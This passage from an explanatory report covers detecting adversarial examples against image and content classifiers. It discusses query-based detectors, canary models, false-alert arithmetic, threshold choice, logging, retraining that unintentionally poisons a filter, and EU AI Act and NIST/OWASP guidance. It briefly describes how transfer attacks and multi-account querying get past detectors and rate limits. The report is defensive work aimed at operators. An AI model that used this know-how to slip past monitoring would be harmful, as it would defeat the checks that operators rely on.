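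The researchers mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary photographs and 2,000 camera pictures. The table gives averages over five attacks. "False alerts" means the share of flagged queries that were not part of an attack. This share depends on the mix of queries and is not the usual false-positive rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | False alerts | ImageNet: attack queries caught | False alerts |
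|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted settings | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera pictures. The adjusted settings removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed a third to almost half of the attack queries. The new detector avoided this trade-off in the test, although the camera pictures arrived in random order, which would hide any natural trend in their probabilities. It raised no false alarms in a separate test with successive camera pictures, but a camera that follows one slowly changing scene could still produce correlated probabilities without an attack.

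Query records can also help investigators after an attack. *SEA* (2023) uses them to identify the attack method. It found that two attacks in a popular software library sent more than half of their queries twice, which made that library easy to recognise.

### Attacks that leave no series of queries

A stateful detector can't catch an attack prepared on another model. Chen and colleagues point out that preparing such an attack may require no queries to the deployed classifier. The adversarial example then arrives as a single input, with no similar queries before it.

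The canary misses some of the same attacks. An adversarial example made on another model that also fools the deployed one has already transferred once, so it may be more likely to fool a canary too. An attack built by querying the deployed classifier leaves a series of similar inputs in the query records and may exploit weaknesses that the canary doesn't share. Random human checks work equally well against both kinds of attack, provided a person can recognise the wrong label, but they need large samples when attacks are rare.

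## What do false alarms cost, and how should monitoring be set up?

When attacks are rare, nearly all of a detector's alerts are false. Each false alert takes a reviewer's time or blocks an innocent user, so operators often have to choose a less sensitive setting and let more attacks through. The best setting depends on how common attacks are, how many alerts people can review and how much harm a missed attack does.

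### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a photo-sharing site's content filter receives 1,000,000 images a day and labels each one "allowed" or "forbidden". Of these, 100 are adversarial examples, which are forbidden images altered so that the filter allows them. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 90 of the attacks. It also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 ordinary images, so only about one alert in 560 is for an actual attack.

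If the detector had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still caught 90 attacks, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, and 8% of all alerts would be real. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{q \times \text{TPR}}{q \times \text{TPR} + (1-q) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here $q$ is the attack share, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. For half of the alerts to be real at this attack share, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%. Researchers usually report detection rates at an FPR of 1% or 5%.

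If a reviewer needs one minute per image and works eight hours a day, the site needs 104 reviewers at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only two or three at 0.1%. The site could avoid this work by automatically blocking every flagged image, but it would then wrongly block 50,000 images a day at the 5% rate, or 1,000 at 0.1%.

Reviewers who see one real attack in 560 alerts may also stop looking carefully. If they miss half of the 90 attacks flagged, the site stops only 45 of the 100. A setting that raises fewer alerts and flags only 60 attacks would stop more, provided the reviewers stayed alert. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange guide to AI security, lists alert fatigue as a factor to consider when setting thresholds.

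Some systems face far more attacks than others. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US company that verifies identity by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, or over 400 a day. People wore masks or used deepfakes or other people's pictures, often to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. The phishing detector described earlier sent uncertain web pages to analysts, and about one in 46 of those pages was adversarial. Reviewing alerts is much more worthwhile at such rates than at one in 560.

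### Choosing an alert threshold

OWASP recommends testing a detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false-positive rate is still acceptable. The acceptable rate can be based on how many alerts reviewers can handle. If the site's reviewers can handle about 1,000 a day, the threshold should be the score that 0.1% of ordinary images exceed.

Estimating that score accurately takes many ordinary images. In a sample of 10,000, only about ten exceed it, give or take three, so the real number of alerts could easily be 30% higher or lower than planned. With a million images, the typical error is about 3%.

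The other approach is to compare costs. In the invented example below, each review costs $1, reviewers recognise every attack they see, and 100 of the day's million images are attacks. The last three columns give the total daily cost of reviews and missed attacks.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alerts | $100 per miss | $1,000 per miss | $10,000 per miss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
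| 0.01% | 40 | 100 | $6,100 | $60,100 | $600,100 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | $5,100 | $41,100 | $401,100 |
| 1% | 80 | 10,000 | $12,100 | $30,100 | $210,100 |
| 5% | 90 | 50,000 | $51,100 | $60,100 | $150,100 |

The cheapest false-positive rate is 0.1% if a missed attack costs $100, 1% if it costs $1,000 and 5% if it costs $10,000. Raising the rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 20 more attacks but adds 9,000 false alerts, or about 450 reviews per extra attack. At $1 per review, this saves money only if a missed attack costs more than about $450. Going from 1% to 5% takes about 4,000 reviews per extra attack.

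Both figures depend on the share of inputs that are attacks. If there were ten attacks a day instead of 100, catching each extra attack would take ten times as many reviews.

The two approaches can lead to different settings. If a miss costs $1,000 but the reviewers can handle only 1,000 alerts a day, the site has to use the 0.1% setting, even though the 1% setting would cost less overall. In that case, the site has a reason to hire more reviewers.

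The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) isn't enough to make the choice, because it doesn't account for costs or the attack share. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also catch very different shares of attacks at the false-positive rates an operator can accept. For example, detector A might give half of all attacks a higher score than any ordinary image but be unable to distinguish the other half from ordinary images. Detector B might score every attack like a random image from the more suspicious half of ordinary traffic. Both would have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detector A would catch 50 of the 100 daily attacks, while detector B would catch about one attack every five days.

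A second check can reduce the number of false alerts from a sensitive detector. Suppose the site uses the 5% setting but sends a flagged image to a reviewer only if a canary model also disagrees with the filter. If the canary disagrees on 75% of attacks and 5% of ordinary images, reviewers receive about 68 attacks and 2,500 false alerts. They see more attacks than at the 0.1% setting and far fewer false alerts than at 1%.

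This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. An unusual but legitimate picture may well trigger both, so the site should measure the combined false-positive rate on its own traffic.

### A content filter from log to alert

With this two-step check, the site's monitoring could look as follows.

| Check | When it runs | Who receives the alert | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
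| Detector, then canary model | On every image; the canary only if the detector flags it | Moderators | Hold the image until someone has reviewed it |
| Similarity to earlier uploads | On every image | Security team | Slow down or suspend the account |
| Mix of labels and confidences | Every hour and every day | Engineers | Look for a harmless cause, then check more images |
| Random sample | 1,000 images a day | Moderators | Pass confirmed attacks to the security team |

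The moderators then have to review about 3,600 images a day, which takes seven or eight people. If 0.01% of images are attacks, a month of random samples has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

For each upload, the log should record the time, the account, the image's fingerprint and the filter's version. It should also record the probability of each label, the detector's and canary's scores, what the site did with the image, and any reviewer's verdict.

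OWASP also advises logging changes to the system, such as new model versions, rollbacks and altered safeguards. An engineer alerted to a shift in the label mix can then check whether a new version went live at the same time. If the system didn't change, moderators can review extra random images from the affected hours.

A useful alert includes an identifier, the time, the suspected kind of attack, its source and severity, and the request and response that triggered it. OWASP suggests adding possible next steps, so the person on duty doesn't have to work them out under pressure.

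The site also needs to test its monitoring, because a monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. Engineers could submit a few known adversarial examples every week and check that the alerts reach a moderator. They should mark these images in the log so that nobody counts them as real attacks or trains a model on them.

Hiding the filter's confidence from users removes a signal that attackers can use to search for adversarial examples, although they can still estimate the confidence by submitting small variations of one image. Rate limits slow the search. OWASP calculates that at one query per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. One that needs 1,000 takes 17 hours, however, and ten accounts could finish it in under two hours. Rate limits don't stop transfer attacks, which need no queries to the filter.

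### Hold, review, switch or retrain?

The right response depends on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm a delay would do. A website can hold a suspicious holiday photograph for ten minutes while a reviewer checks it, because the delay does little harm. A car approaching a stop sign has no time for a review, so its designers need a safe default, such as slowing down. OWASP describes responses ranging from logging alone to stopping the system, and warns that harsh automatic responses can disrupt legitimate use when the alert is false.

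Switching to a more robust model makes sense mainly during a campaign. If the site's filters behaved like the ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier, a permanent switch would add about 26,000 mistakes a day on ordinary images and stop 68 attacks. The site could also use the robust model only for accounts that have triggered alerts.

Reverting to an older version of the filter helps if someone has tampered with the model or its training data, but it does little against adversarial examples because the older version probably has similar weaknesses.

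Retraining the filter on confirmed attacks with their correct labels can make it resist similar attacks, though not necessarily other kinds. Retraining takes longer than the other responses, so the site should hold suspicious images in the meantime.

### How retraining can absorb an attack

Many operators regularly retrain their models on recent inputs to keep up with natural changes. If the site used its filter's decisions as training labels, every undetected attack would enter the training set labeled as an allowed image. The new version could then learn to treat the attack's pattern as a sign of harmless content, which would turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack even if the attacker never intended it.

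At 100 successful attacks a day, a month's training data would contain 3,000 such images out of 30 million. That is too few to noticeably change overall accuracy, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem. The images might still affect how the filter labels similar ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers on only a few inputs, as notoriously difficult to defend against.

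Detectors have the same weakness. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors for industrial plants. Engineers often retrain these detectors on operating data because sensor readings drift as equipment ages. Researchers showed that false sensor readings during retraining could make a detector accept those readings and later miss a real attack. For example, an alarm might sound when the pressure is 10 units above last month's average. If readings are 8 units too high for a month, the alarm level for the next month also rises by 8 units.

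Several methods screen training data for harmful examples. One adds each example to the training set and rejects it if the model becomes less accurate. Another trains several models on different parts of the data and has them vote on which examples look abnormal. Others flag outliers or examples on which a group of models disagrees. The survey presents these methods mainly as defences against poisoning that damages the whole model.

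The first method would probably miss the site's problem if the accuracy test contained only ordinary images, because a few mislabelled attacks barely affect those. The test set should therefore also include confirmed attacks. The site can take further precautions:

- Train only on labels from a source other than the filter, such as moderators' decisions.
- Keep a fixed set of confirmed attacks out of training, and release a new version only if it does at least as well on them as the old one.
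- Store each training set together with a record of where its images came from, so that engineers can remove bad ones later.

Independent labels don't remove the risk completely. In malware detection, attackers can submit files to the public platforms from which companies collect training data, so they can choose the files even when someone else assigns the labels.

### What logging costs in privacy

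Monitoring requires the operator to keep information about people who have done nothing wrong. A log of every upload could preserve photographs that users later delete, and it links each one to an account and a time. False alerts also reduce privacy, because a stranger looks at each flagged image. At a false-positive rate of 5%, strangers would look at 50,000 innocent images a day.

The site can store less data and better protect users' privacy by keeping some records longer than others. Scores, labels and model versions take little space and reveal little, so it could keep them for months. It needs copies of only the images that moderators review, about 0.4% of uploads. It can also replace account names with codes and store the key separately.

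Deleting all logs after a few days would protect privacy better but could make an attack impossible to investigate. Among the publicly documented AI incidents mentioned at the beginning, the median time to detection was 30 days when the evaluation itself was at fault. OWASP recommends keeping logs long enough for analysis but notes that privacy law and contracts may limit this.

Storing fingerprints instead of images protects privacy only partly, because someone with the log and a copy of a particular photograph could compute the photograph's fingerprint and check whether a user had uploaded it. Adding a secret value before computing each fingerprint prevents this, unless the secret leaks with the log.

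### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's binding rules on adversarial examples apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is part of a product they cover. An ordinary content or malware filter would normally fall under neither annex.

*Article 15* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's information site, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names adversarial examples and requires developers to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or maximum false-positive rate, and instead calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks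 and measurement methods.

Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article doesn't specify whether this includes accuracy under attack. If a system keeps learning after release, developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining a filter on its own mistakes could create such a loop.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and compares their legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Article 15 covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks by outsiders in another, but Nolte et al. note that both adversarial and natural causes can change a model's outputs. An operator who sees an unexplained change in the label mix may therefore not know at first which paragraph is relevant.

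As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with Article 15. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems covered by Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that difficulties with technical standards helped cause the delay.

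*Article 72* on the AI Act Service Desk requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life after release, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 15. Companies that use the system may supply the data. The monitoring must follow a written plan and be proportionate to the risks. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

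The article doesn't prescribe a statistical test or sample size, but a developer who tracked only server errors and response times would struggle to show that a system was still accurate and robust.

The starting date for Article 72 is less clear than that for Article 15. The postponement covers only the part of the Act that classifies high-risk systems and sets out their requirements and related duties. Article 72 is in a different part, which kept the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, lists Article 72 as applying since that date to high-risk systems under the first part of Annex I.

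However, neither the rules that define these systems nor the requirements that monitoring should check apply yet. The amended Act also exempts systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 72 therefore seems to have little practical effect so far, although a court or regulator could read it differently.

That exemption may last for years, because later copies of an exempt product are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The European Union's explanation of the rule doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear when an update against new attacks would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

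### Voluntary guidance

The current final edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST's AI 100-2 of March 2025, is not legally binding. It sets no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. Besides adversarial training, it lists two kinds of defence that have remained effective, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common label. For some inputs, this mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain Euclidean size can alter the label. Formal verification proves that a network's label stays the same under every change within a limit, but it is too slow for many large networks.

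All three can reduce how many attacks succeed, but they lower accuracy or require more computation. They don't replace monitoring, because none of them alerts an operator to an attack in progress.

The draft successor, SP 2400-102, is open for public comment from 9 November to 18 December 2026. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce answers. Until NIST publishes a final version, operators of ordinary classifiers can keep using the 2025 edition.

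OWASP's guidance is also voluntary but more practical, with advice on logs, alerts and responses. OWASP says detectors that look for unusual inputs are "often ineffective" against evasion because adversarial examples resemble normal inputs. It recommends combining such detectors with access controls, rate limits and checks on series of queries.

Formal standards are less specific. OWASP notes that ISO 27002, a widely used information-security standard, covers logging and monitoring but doesn't describe the AI attack patterns to look for. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, covers monitoring only in general terms, and no ISO/IEC standard yet covers the detection of individual adversarial inputs. An operator can therefore follow these standards and still have no check that would reveal an adversarial example.
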